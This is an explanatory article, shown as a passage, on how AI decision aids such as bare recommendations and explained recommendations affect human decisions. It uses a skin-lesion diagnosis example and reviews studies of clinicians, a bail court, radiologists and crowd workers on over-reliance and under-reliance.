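# Four ways for AI to support a human decision: recommendations, explained recommendations, interpretable models and cognitive forcing

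## What should an AI decision aid help a person do?

A decision aid is a system that helps a person decide but leaves them the final say. Decision aids are older than machine learning. Hoffman and Yates (2005), in *Decision making*, counted expert systems and systems that use statistical methods to assist diagnosis as decision aids. Most current aids use a machine-learning model to estimate, from past cases, how likely each answer is in a new case. Researchers have tested such aids on medical diagnosis, loan applications and forecasts of whether a defendant will reoffend.

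Designers of early aids assumed that people would consider a good recommendation and follow it when they should. The computer scientist Tim Miller disputed that assumption in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), where he compared four designs:

- The system displays a recommendation, the single answer it rates as best or most likely, and nothing more.
- The system displays a recommendation with reasons, such as the features of the case that drove it.
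- The recommendation comes from an intrinsically interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation.
- The interface makes the person think about the case before the answer appears, a technique that psychologists call cognitive forcing.

Miller argued that all four designs fall short, and proposed "evaluative AI", in which the system gives evidence for and against each option the person wants to consider. He judged the designs by a standard he built from a theory of decision making unrelated to AI.

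### Ten issues and six criteria

The psychologist J. Frank Yates developed the theory. Early in his career, a student asked him whether decision theory could help her choose between an Indian marriage and an American one, and he found that it was almost no help. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *J. Frank Yates and a Decision-Making Theory for the Real World*, he later looked for more such cases: "I asked people to embarrass decision-making research." He also drew on the flowcharts that the US National Transportation Safety Board used to explain plane crashes. He concluded that every decision raises the same ten issues, and that people always settle them, if only by default.

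Yates and Georges Potworowski set out these "cardinal decision issues" in 2012. In Miller's summary they are need (why decide at all?), mode (who decides, and how?), investment (what resources go into deciding?), options (what could we do?), possibilities (what could happen if we did it?), judgement (which of those things would happen?), value (how much would the people affected care?), trade-offs (how do we balance all this and settle on an action?), acceptability (how do we get others to accept the decision?) and implementation (how do we carry it out?). In *Decision Management*, Yates groups possibilities and judgement under anticipating outcomes, and value and trade-offs under taste. This division is useful because a model trained on past cases can provide a good deal of information about outcomes but usually none about taste.

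Miller turned the five issues from options to trade-offs into criteria for a good decision aid. He set aside need, mode, investment and implementation as less relevant to AI research. He also left out acceptability without explaining why, though it might well matter to a doctor who needs a patient's consent. He added a sixth criterion, that a good aid should be understandable, so that people can tell how much to trust it and catch its mistakes.

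The six criteria are theoretical proposals. Miller calls his work a position paper and reports no experiment showing that an aid that meets more of them leads to better decisions. Yates did draw on real decisions and crashes, but that material concerns how people decide and where they go wrong, so a designer cannot use it to determine which kind of software would correct those errors.

### A lesion with seven possible diagnoses

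Suppose that a doctor is examining a lesion on a patient's back. It is asymmetric and scarred, it itches and sometimes bleeds, and it has recently changed colour. Miller uses much the same example, with seven possible diagnoses from a 2018 public challenge in classifying images of skin lesions. A model analyses the photograph and gives these probabilities:

| Diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Melanoma, a cancer of the pigment cells that can spread early | 48% |
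| Basal cell carcinoma, a common cancer that grows slowly and rarely spreads | 30% |
| Actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage that sometimes turns cancerous | 15% |
| Melanocytic nevus (a mole), benign keratosis, dermatofibroma and vascular lesion, together | 7% |

The percentages are fictional, and Miller concedes in a footnote that these three diagnoses would seldom be the leading candidates together in practice, because actinic keratosis is quite different from the other two. The case is still a good test of a decision aid. The model's top answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a doctor who sees only "melanoma" misses much of what the model calculated.

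An aid can help the doctor find *options* and narrow them down to the realistic ones. It could bring up a diagnosis she had not thought of, or it could grey out the four diagnoses that together account for 7% and leave her with three. But if the percentages are sound, in 7 of every 100 such cases the true diagnosis will be one that the aid has greyed out.

The word "option" is ambiguous here, which affects everything built on the criteria. Yates uses it to mean an action, whereas the options in Miller's lesion example are diagnoses. This doctor could cut the lesion out, take a small sample for the laboratory (a biopsy), refer the patient to a specialist, or photograph the lesion and look again in three months. An aid can be very good at shortening the list of diagnoses without helping the doctor choose among these actions.

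*Possibilities* are the outcomes that each option could lead to. A biopsy could show whether the lesion is a melanoma, or it could miss one because the sample came from the wrong part of the lesion, and it will leave a small scar either way. Waiting could be harmless, or it could let a cancer grow for three months. An aid helps on this criterion if it points out outcomes that a doctor might otherwise overlook.

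*Judgement* means working out which outcomes are most likely. The model's 48% helps with this, at least for the diagnosis. To judge the option of waiting, the doctor would also want to know how likely a melanoma of this size is to spread within three months, which an image classifier does not estimate.

For *value*, the aid should help identify the good and bad effects of each option on everyone with a stake in it. The patient may fear surgery or uncertainty, may or may not mind a scar, and may have to pay for the biopsy. The clinic has a limited number of appointments. An aid could list these effects or prompt the doctor to ask the patient about them.

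Help with *trade-offs* brings the other considerations together for each option. Here, a display might show what the patient could gain and lose from a biopsy and from waiting. Because a missed melanoma is so much worse than a needless scar, a biopsy can be the better choice even when melanoma is unlikely, so the most likely diagnosis is not enough to decide what to do.

Finally, an *understandable* aid lets the doctor see how and why it works and when it fails. She might want to know which parts of the image raised the probability of melanoma, how often lesions with a score near 48% turned out to be melanomas, and whether the training photographs included skin like this patient's.

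None of Miller's six definitions requires the aid to supply the answer. They all begin with the word "help", and he points out that they cover much more than recommendations and judgements, the usual focus of explainable AI (the field that develops explanations of what models do).

### Judging the lesion and judging the aid

Unlike the other five, the last criterion concerns the aid rather than the patient. Once the doctor sees the model's output, they have two things to work out. Miller separates these step by step, and his comparison, applied to the lesion, is as follows.

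| | Judging the lesion | Judging the aid |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | An asymmetric lesion that itches, bleeds and has changed colour | An output of 48% for melanoma |
| Candidate explanations | The seven diagnoses | The image features and calculations that could have produced the output |
| Evidence | The lesion's appearance, the patient's history, a biopsy | Explanations of the output, the model's past record |
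| Conclusion | How likely each diagnosis is | Why the model gave this output, and whether to rely on it here |

The two judgements can differ. A model might give melanoma a high score because someone drew a pen mark beside the lesion before photographing it. A doctor who discovers this learns that the output is worthless, but she learns nothing about the lesion, which may still be a melanoma. A model can also weigh the right features and still give its highest score to the wrong disease.

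Miller objects that explainable AI mostly serves the right-hand column. An explanation of the output helps the doctor decide whether to believe it, but she must then work out what that means for the patient. He wants the aid to support the left-hand column directly. Whether that improves decisions is an empirical question, but the distinction between the columns holds either way, and it helps explain how people can understand a model better without diagnosing any better.

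### How experts test a first idea

Both columns describe the same kind of thinking. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called it abductive reasoning, which means forming hypotheses that would explain an observation and judging how likely they are. In Miller's five-step summary of Peirce's account, a person observes something surprising, generates possible explanations, looks for evidence that supports or undermines them, adopts the one that fits best, and reconsiders if new evidence arrives. The doctor sees a lesion that has changed colour, thinks of basal cell carcinoma and melanoma, checks the border and the history, settles on one for now, and reconsiders when the laboratory results arrive.

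The hard step is weighing the possibilities. Miller's lecture slides, *Explainable AI is Dead! Long Live Explainable AI!*, illustrate this with a puzzle from a 1993 psychology paper. A woman has gained weight, feels tired and is nauseous. One explanation is that she has stopped exercising (80%), has mononucleosis (50%) and has a stomach virus (50%). The other is that she is pregnant (15%). If the three separate causes are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%, which is higher than 15%. Yet many readers will be drawn to pregnancy because it accounts for everything at once. People judge explanations by how much they cover and how simple they are, as well as by how probable they are, so a list of probabilities leaves out some of what a person weighs.

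Peirce's account is philosophical, so Miller turns to the data/frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues for evidence about how experts actually proceed. In *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2*, Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) hold that people making sense of events always start from some viewpoint, however minimal, called a frame. A frame is broader than a hypothesis because it is a working picture of what is going on, and it directs attention. In *Data-Frame Theory*, Klein describes sensemaking as fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data. A doctor whose starting frame is basal cell carcinoma notices the scarring and the bleeding, which fit. She also knows from the frame what should be absent. If she then sees that the lesion is asymmetric and has changed colour, she must either explain those findings away or change the frame.

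Miller interprets this research as showing that experts use intuition to reach a few likely options quickly, then consider them one at a time, and that good experts look for evidence against an option as well as for it. In support, he cites a 2003 doctoral thesis by J. W. Rudolph on trainee anaesthetists. The best performers reached a conclusion quickly and then tried to disprove it. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

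If that result holds generally, it counts against two tempting designs. An aid that presents only the case for its own answer gives the doctor nothing she could use to refute it. An aid that tries to suppress her first hunch, on the grounds that intuition is biased, removes the hypothesis she would have tested. Much of Miller's case for evaluative AI rests on this reasoning.

However, a description of how people decide is weaker grounds for designing an aid than it seems. Klein and his colleagues describe experts working without a machine, and Rudolph's trainees had no AI system to consult. An aid could closely fit the natural process but add little, because the expert already does that work. It could also help by departing from that process, for instance when the model is more accurate than the doctor's hunch. The theory is less useful for novices, who may have no good first idea to test.

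### Measuring whether the aid helped

Experiments cannot observe most of this directly, so researchers compare people's final decisions with the right answers. The simplest measure is *accuracy*, the share of final decisions that are correct. *Over-reliance* means following the system when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting its answer when it is right. *Complementary performance* means that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

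Accuracy alone does not show whether a person relies on an aid appropriately. Suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 lesions correctly, and the aid gets 80 right. Working with the aid, she rejects 8 of its 80 correct answers and gets those cases wrong, so her under-reliance is 10%. She follows 12 of its 20 wrong answers, so her over-reliance is 60%, and she diagnoses the other 8 correctly herself. Her total is 72 + 8 = 80. A colleague who accepts every answer without reading it also scores 80, with over-reliance of 100% and under-reliance of zero. The aid improved the first doctor's accuracy by ten points, but the pair did no better than the aid alone. If she had caught two more of its errors, they would have scored 82 and achieved complementary performance.

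Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure people are. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 to grade weather forecasts, includes confidence. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0, averaged over all cases. Lower scores are better. The model's 48% probability that this lesion is a melanoma gives a score of (0.48 − 1)² = 0.27 if it is one and (0.48 − 0)² = 0.23 if it is not. A doctor who sees the word "melanoma" and becomes 90% sure scores 0.01 if she is right and 0.81 if she is wrong. For a question with seven possible answers, researchers can add up the squared differences for all seven.

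Studies differ in which of these measures they use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI advice when they should. Sixteen measured accuracy, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance, so the field has paid more attention to people who rely on AI too much than to people who ignore good advice. The Brier score is not among the measures the review lists. Many of the experiments also asked participants how much they trusted the system, but trust is an attitude and may not match how much a person actually relies on the system. A person can report great trust in a system that merely agrees with her, and can rely on one she distrusts because she has nothing better.

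Studies count over-reliance in different ways. For example, an aid might recommend melanoma when the lesion is really a basal cell carcinoma, and two doctors might both enter melanoma as their final answer. One had settled on melanoma before she saw the screen, while the other had written down basal cell carcinoma and switched. The traditional count, which about half of the 22 studies used, includes both doctors as over-reliant, although the aid changed only one diagnosis. The formula in the review's appendix counts only the doctor who switched. Two experiments may therefore report over-reliance rates that aren't comparable, so a reader needs to check what each one counted.

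Ten of the studies used a newer pair of measures that deals with this problem. When the person starts out wrong and the aid is right, *relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer. When the person starts out right and the aid is wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the person keeps their answer. Both require a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice, and 20 of the 22 studies collected one by asking for an initial decision. But asking for a decision before showing the recommendation is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so an experiment that measures reliance this way applies cognitive forcing to every participant, including those meant to get a plain recommendation.

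Another reason for caution is that 20 of the 22 studies relied on lay people or online crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI system instead of building one. Such studies provide little evidence about dermatologists, who use their training to form an initial diagnosis that they can then test, and who are accountable to their patients.

The measures also miss some of the six criteria. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly applied reliance measures to classification tasks, where each case has a fixed right answer and the person accepts or rejects the advice. Such measures can show whether the doctor named the right disease, but not whether she thought of a referral or weighed the scar against the risk as the patient would have wished. An aid could therefore help her with value or trade-offs without changing any of these scores.

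## What happens when the system only gives a recommendation?

The simplest decision aid gives only one answer. In the lesion case, the software picks the most probable of the seven diagnoses and displays only "melanoma". The doctor then accepts it or enters a different one. Some aids show a ranked list, but Miller notes that one answer is typical.

The doctor now knows that the model rated melanoma above each of the other six diagnoses, but not by how much. The screen would look the same whether the model had put melanoma at 99% or at 20% with the other six close behind.

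The display helps the doctor least when she disagrees with it. Suppose the patient's history convinces her that the lesion is not a melanoma. If the history doesn't favour any of the other diagnoses over the rest, she could rescale the model's probabilities for them, which total 52%, to add up to 100%. Basal cell carcinoma would rise from 30% to 58%, and actinic keratosis would rise to 29%. But the software doesn't show her these probabilities, so once she rejects its recommendation, it gives her no help in choosing among the other diagnoses.

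### Why reliance goes wrong in both directions

Miller points out that a person who sees only a recommendation can judge it only by the system's general accuracy and her own knowledge. Suppose the aid diagnoses 80 of every 100 lesions correctly. That figure is the same for every lesion, so it can't help the doctor find the 20 errors. It could even mislead her in this case, because the model assigns only a 48% probability to its answer being right.

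When the system gives only a recommendation, the user has only her own knowledge to judge it by. If she has a firm view, she will tend to accept recommendations that agree with it and reject the others, including some that would have corrected her. If she has no view, she has no grounds for objecting and will accept the system's errors along with its correct answers. She can therefore rely on the system too little in some cases and too much in others, even if she has no bias for or against machines.

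*Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that an answer must be right because a machine produced it. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported an experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and they followed its advice even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

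*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an answer from a machine when one would have accepted the same answer from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015. Their participants lost confidence in a statistical forecaster faster than in a human one after seeing both make the same mistake.

The same person can show both tendencies at different times, depending on what she has seen the aid do. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, cite studies in which people became sceptical after a system's early mistakes and later relied on it too little. Clinicians can also develop alert fatigue and stop responding to a tool that warns them too often.

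Another explanation, from Miller, is that experts fall back on their own expertise while novices over-rely on the tool. He cites a study of intensive-care clinicians, but its results don't show this.

### What intensive-care clinicians did with treatment recommendations

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues gave 24 clinicians from a large US hospital system four real patient cases from a hospital database. Each patient had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the clinician decided whether to change the intravenous fluids and the vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and talked through the decision.

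The recommendations came from a working model trained on the records of 18,143 patients. It assigns a patient to one of 750 states, then picks the combination of fluid and vasopressor doses, out of 25, that it estimates will do most to prevent death. No one had yet tested at the bedside whether following its recommendations saves lives.

Every clinician treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a recommendation in plain text, which is the design this section covers. For the third, the recommendation came with a chart of the features that had influenced the model, and for the fourth, it came with a chart comparing five possible treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

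Clinicians chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time, whichever display they saw. They chose it 33% of the time without seeing the recommendation, so most of the apparent agreement was coincidence. The charts made clinicians rate the AI as more useful but didn't make them follow it more often.

The recordings showed four patterns of response.

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with the recommendation |
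|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Made every decision on their own assessment |
| Negotiate | 12 | Weighed its parts separately, often adopting some and rejecting or postponing others |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed it completely or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Accepted at least some part of it every time |

The 24 clinicians made 72 decisions with AI. The recommendation had no influence on 45 of them, and in 12 the clinician adopted it completely.

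Half of the clinicians negotiated with the recommendation rather than simply accepting or rejecting it, the two responses usually considered. One agreed that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to give fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Another agreed with giving fluids but thought the dose was far too small: "To me that's like sprinkling water on her." Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four patterns to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable treatments and could override the parts of the recommendation that didn't suit the patient. That's plausible, but nobody knows the right treatment for these patients, so the study can't show that the negotiators chose better.

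It is equally hard to say how much of the resistance was algorithm aversion. Eight clinicians expected the model to follow the standard guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors. When it recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure seemed adequate, one of them said, "I'm rapidly losing faith in Sepsis AI." Eleven wanted information the model didn't have, such as an ultrasound scan or the patient's response to having their legs raised. A doctor with no prejudice against machines might object for the same reasons.

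Seniority did not explain the patterns. Both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in the unit, but two of the seven who ignored the AI were not attendings. Sivaraman and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that experts dismiss advice while novices over-rely on it, and describe their own findings as contrary to that idea.

A recommendation may also unsettle people who don't follow it. Without AI, 63% of decisions matched what most of the attending physicians had chosen unaided, compared with 50% with AI. Of the 36 decisions made with AI that departed from this consensus, only 6 fully matched the model's recommendation. These differences could be due to chance, since there were only 24 decisions per display. Practice may also have affected the results, because every clinician saw the displays in the same order.

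### A randomised trial in a bail court

Researchers need to compare outcomes to find out whether recommendations improve decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail.

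The aid was the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring formula that uses a person's age and criminal history. It gives separate scores for the risk of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. In a random half of cases, the judge received both the scores and the recommendation, so the trial tested slightly more than a recommendation alone. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests.

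The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues shows how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations, including those that the judge never saw.

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Judge did not see it | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |

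The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, up from 69.9% without it. The share of people facing cash bail hardly changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, but the aid changed which people faced it. When the aid recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 52% of cases after seeing the recommendation, compared with 43% otherwise. When the aid recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 11% of cases after seeing the recommendation, down from 15%.

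It is harder to establish whether these decisions were better. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, and demanding cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The court can observe the first kind but not the second, because nobody knows what someone required to post cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

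Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 75 of every 100 people would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. If the judge alone gives a signature bond to 58 of them, 17 face needless bail. If the judge with the aid gives a signature bond to 60, 15 face needless bail, two fewer. Researchers can calculate that difference by subtracting 58 from 60, both of which they can get from the records, without knowing the 75.

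Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake, or in the two combined. The aid's own accuracy helps explain this. If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge's unaided decisions are better than the aid's recommendations for anyone who considers a needless bail order at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who reoffends. At lower ratios, the data don't clearly show which is better. Agreeing more often with an aid like this is no improvement, and a judge who often overrides it is not necessarily relying on it too little.

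These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The same judge also worked with the aid in some cases and without it in others, so anything the judge learned from the scores could have carried over into the cases without them, which would hide part of the aid's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to limit this by using only first arrests. An earlier analysis found no sign of carry-over, but its test may have been too weak to detect any.

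Wang and Baiocchi show that trials which randomise case by case can give biased estimates when people's behaviour changes as they use a decision aid. They recommend giving the aid to some decision makers throughout, to others never, and to the rest for periods with staggered start and end dates. Researchers could then separate the effect of first seeing an aid from the effect of getting used to it, and measure how well people decide after losing it. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes.

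Still, the Dane County result fits the wider evidence. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### How radiologists combined a prediction with their own judgement

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment that varied what professional radiologists could see. On average, the radiologists performed no better with AI predictions, but they did improve when given contextual information, meaning information about the case that the AI did not have.

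According to Agarwal and colleagues, the predictions could have helped, but the radiologists gave them too little weight and wrongly treated them as statistically independent of their own information.

The lesion case shows why independence matters. The correct way to combine the evidence is

odds after both = starting odds × strength of her own reading × strength of the AI's prediction, given her reading

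where "strength" means how many times likelier the evidence is if the lesion is a melanoma than if it isn't. Say the doctor starts with odds of 1 to 4, a 20% chance of melanoma. Her own reading of the lesion has a strength of 3, which brings her to 3 to 4, or 43%. The AI's prediction would also have a strength of 3 if it were the only evidence. If she multiplies again, she gets 9 to 4, or 69%.

But if she and the AI are both reacting to the same uneven border, the prediction mostly repeats what she already knows, and she counts the border twice by treating the prediction as independent of her own reading. Given that reading, the prediction's strength might be only 1.5, which would make the correct figure 53%.

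The doctor can also make the opposite error and give the AI too little weight. If the AI has picked up something she missed, she should give its prediction the full weight of 3. If she habitually discounts it to 1.5, she reaches only 53% when she should reach 69%. To avoid both errors, she needs to know whether the AI's evidence overlaps with hers, and she can't tell that from the prediction alone.

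One of the experiments, Agarwal (2023), *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence*, ran from January to May 2022, according to its registry entry. Current models may well predict better than the one those radiologists used. Better predictions alone wouldn't correct how people combine them with their own evidence, and underweighting a prediction harms decisions more as the prediction improves.

### When a bare recommendation can be enough

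A bare recommendation takes only a moment to read, and an organisation can apply the design to many cases. Miller, despite his criticism, accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for decisions at scale. He also thinks a bare recommendation can help in a single case, because agreement gives people confidence, though sometimes misplaced, and disagreement can make them reconsider. One intensive-care doctor in Sivaraman's study said that if he and the AI already agreed on the general treatment, he would gladly let it set the fluid dose, because that would be "one less decision" to tax himself with.

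The case for giving only a recommendation is strongest when the aid is much more accurate than the person. In a yes-or-no decision, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. If the aid gets 95 of 100 cases right and the person overrides it in 10, she must correct all five of its errors just to match its accuracy, because the other five overrides turn right answers into wrong ones. If the aid gets 70 right, 10 overrides improve the result when more than five of them fall among its 30 errors. The more accurate the aid, the more selective a person has to be about overriding it, and a bare recommendation gives her little help in deciding when to do so.

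Following the aid every time would solve that problem, but the person would then contribute nothing. Agarwal and colleagues argue that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, it is best to send each case either to a human or to the AI, and rarely to a human with AI assistance. A hospital that did this would work faster and perhaps more accurately, but the system would no longer be a decision aid in the cases sent to the AI.

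A less drastic option is to show the recommendation only where it tends to help. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated such a rule for Dane County. It would show the judge the aid's recommendation only for people who score high on all three risks. They calculated that this would prevent about one mistaken decision per hundred cases, compared with never showing the recommendation.

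## Does explaining a recommendation help people catch its errors?

Designers hope that the reasons given with a recommendation will look sound when the system is right and odd when it is wrong. In most experiments, explanations haven't helped people catch the system's errors. They tend to make people follow the system more often, whether or not it is right. The clearest exceptions are tasks where the explanation lets people check the answer for themselves.

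### What an explanation can contain

*Feature contributions* show how much each part of the case raised or lowered the output. Suppose the model starts from an average risk of 20%. It might add 15 points for the lesion's asymmetry, 12 for the colour change and 6 for the bleeding, then subtract 5 for the scarring, which gives 48%. For a photograph, the contributions are usually shown as a heat map that colours the areas that mattered most.

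If the model is a weighted sum, these numbers are the calculation itself. A neural network has no such list of points, so a second program has to estimate one. LIME, a widely used method, hides parts of the input, records how the output changes, and fits a weighted sum to the changes. The result only approximates the network, and only for cases close to this one.

*Similar past cases* let the doctor compare her patient's lesion with earlier ones. She might see the most similar lesion that was a melanoma beside the most similar one that wasn't, and judge which is the closer match.

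*Stated confidence* is the 48%. It varies from lesion to lesion, so it can direct her attention to the doubtful cases, although it doesn't explain why they are doubtful. It is useful only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 48 of every 100 lesions with that score are melanomas. Neural networks often need a correction to be calibrated.

*Contrastive explanation* answers "why melanoma instead of basal cell carcinoma?" with the findings that separate the two, which here could be the asymmetry, the itching and the recent change of colour.

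A *written rationale* is a paragraph of reasons, which a language model can now produce for almost any answer. It can draw on all the other kinds of explanation, and it reads like a colleague's opinion.

### Miller's objection to contrastive explanations

Miller considers contrastive explanation perhaps the most common form, but objects that it works as persuasion because it offers evidence for the recommended option and against the others. In his prototype display for the lesion, four findings support basal cell carcinoma: the location on the back, the colour, the scarring and the occasional bleeding. A contrastive explanation of "melanoma" would omit these and present only the evidence for melanoma and against basal cell carcinoma.

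It also covers only comparisons with the recommendation. Seven diagnoses make 21 pairs, and asking "why melanoma instead of this one?" addresses only the six that include melanoma. A doctor who has already ruled out melanoma may need to choose between basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, which isn't one of those six pairs.

Miller does credit explanations with some benefits. If the doctor agrees with the recommendation, she can check that her reasons are similar to the ones given. If she disagrees, she may find a reason she had missed.

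Miller's objection applies more to how designers use contrastive explanations than to the method itself. A system could just as well answer "why might this be basal cell carcinoma instead of melanoma?" He expects evaluative AI to use contrastive explanation, along with tools such as weight of evidence, which scores how strongly a finding favours one hypothesis over another.

### An experiment with an AI no better than the people

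By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations improve decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these studies shared a weakness, because the AI alone did better than people did with or without its help. In one study, people estimating house prices were off by $331,000 on average when they worked alone and by $232,000 with the AI's help, while the AI alone was off by $200,000. Anything that makes people copy a system that outperforms them more often will improve their results, even if it gives them no insight into the system's errors.

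Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In two tasks, participants judged whether each of 50 reviews of beers or books was positive or negative. People had scored 87% and 85% in pilot tests, and the AI scored 84%. The third task used 20 multiple-choice questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), on which people had scored 67% and the AI scored 65%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task. On the reviews, participants earned an extra bonus only if they scored above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

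One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw one of three kinds of explanation. The first highlighted the words that supported the recommendation. The second also highlighted evidence for the AI's second choice. The third, an adaptive version, added evidence for the second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. For the LSAT questions, the explanations were short written arguments instead of highlights.

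People working with the AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% in the main study, the AI scored 84%, and people who saw its recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Those who also saw why the AI favoured its answer scored 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. No form of explanation improved scores significantly over showing the recommendation and confidence alone in any task. On the reviews, people did not score significantly higher with highlights that one of the researchers had picked by hand than with the software's.

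These averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining only the recommendation tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but it lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the LSAT questions when the AI was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would roughly cancel a loss of five points on the other eight, even though people would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

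On the book reviews, however, the explanations raised accuracy by 5% in the cases the AI got wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found most of those mistakes obvious and may then have learned to discount the AI.

Showing people evidence for the runner-up did not improve their overall accuracy either. Those who saw the adaptive version did agree with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the designers had intended. One reason their accuracy did not improve is that the AI was still right about 18 of the 25 reviews in its less confident half, so general scepticism about those reviews would lose more correct answers than it gained. This is some evidence against the idea that people only need to see the other side. But the participants still saw a recommendation, so the experiment did not test Miller's alternative.

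Participants valued the explanations anyway. On the LSAT questions, 63% of those who saw the adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. A hospital that chose a diagnostic aid by asking its doctors which display they found most helpful could easily choose one that doesn't improve their diagnoses.

### What a hundred experiments found

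In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

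People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that might explain why some combinations did better than others. They found that neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference, and they suggest that researchers may wish to study explanations less and other factors more.

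Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered far more than whether the AI's recommendation came with an explanation. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite one team that ran the same design on several tasks with an AI that was 73% accurate. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

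The people who most need an explanation may be the least able to judge it. A dermatologist may notice that a heat map has highlighted the wrong part of a lesion, while a trainee may not.

The meta-analysis can't show that explanations never help. It compares results across different experiments, and its single category of "explanation" covers everything from heat maps to written arguments. The results also varied far more than they would by chance, so an average near zero could hide some explanations that help and others that harm.

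Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for such a difference in the same 74 papers. They argue that people in most of the experiments had no chance to learn what a good or bad explanation looks like. Participants in a typical study worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with feedback.

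In the 148 results with explanations but no feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). In the 24 with both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This pattern is plausible because a doctor who learns the true diagnosis after every case could discover that the model tends to be wrong when its heat map highlights areas outside the lesion.

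But none of these studies varied feedback at random, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, so something else about the 24 results could explain the difference. The measure also compares the human-AI team with whichever of the two does better alone, so it doesn't isolate what the explanation added. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned the right answer after every case, and those who saw explanations did better than either the AI or people working alone. Participants did just as well when they saw the AI's confidence without an explanation.

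Feedback would also be hard to provide in a clinic. The doctor may wait days for a biopsy result, and if she decides a lesion is harmless, she may never find out whether she was right.

### When checking is worth the effort

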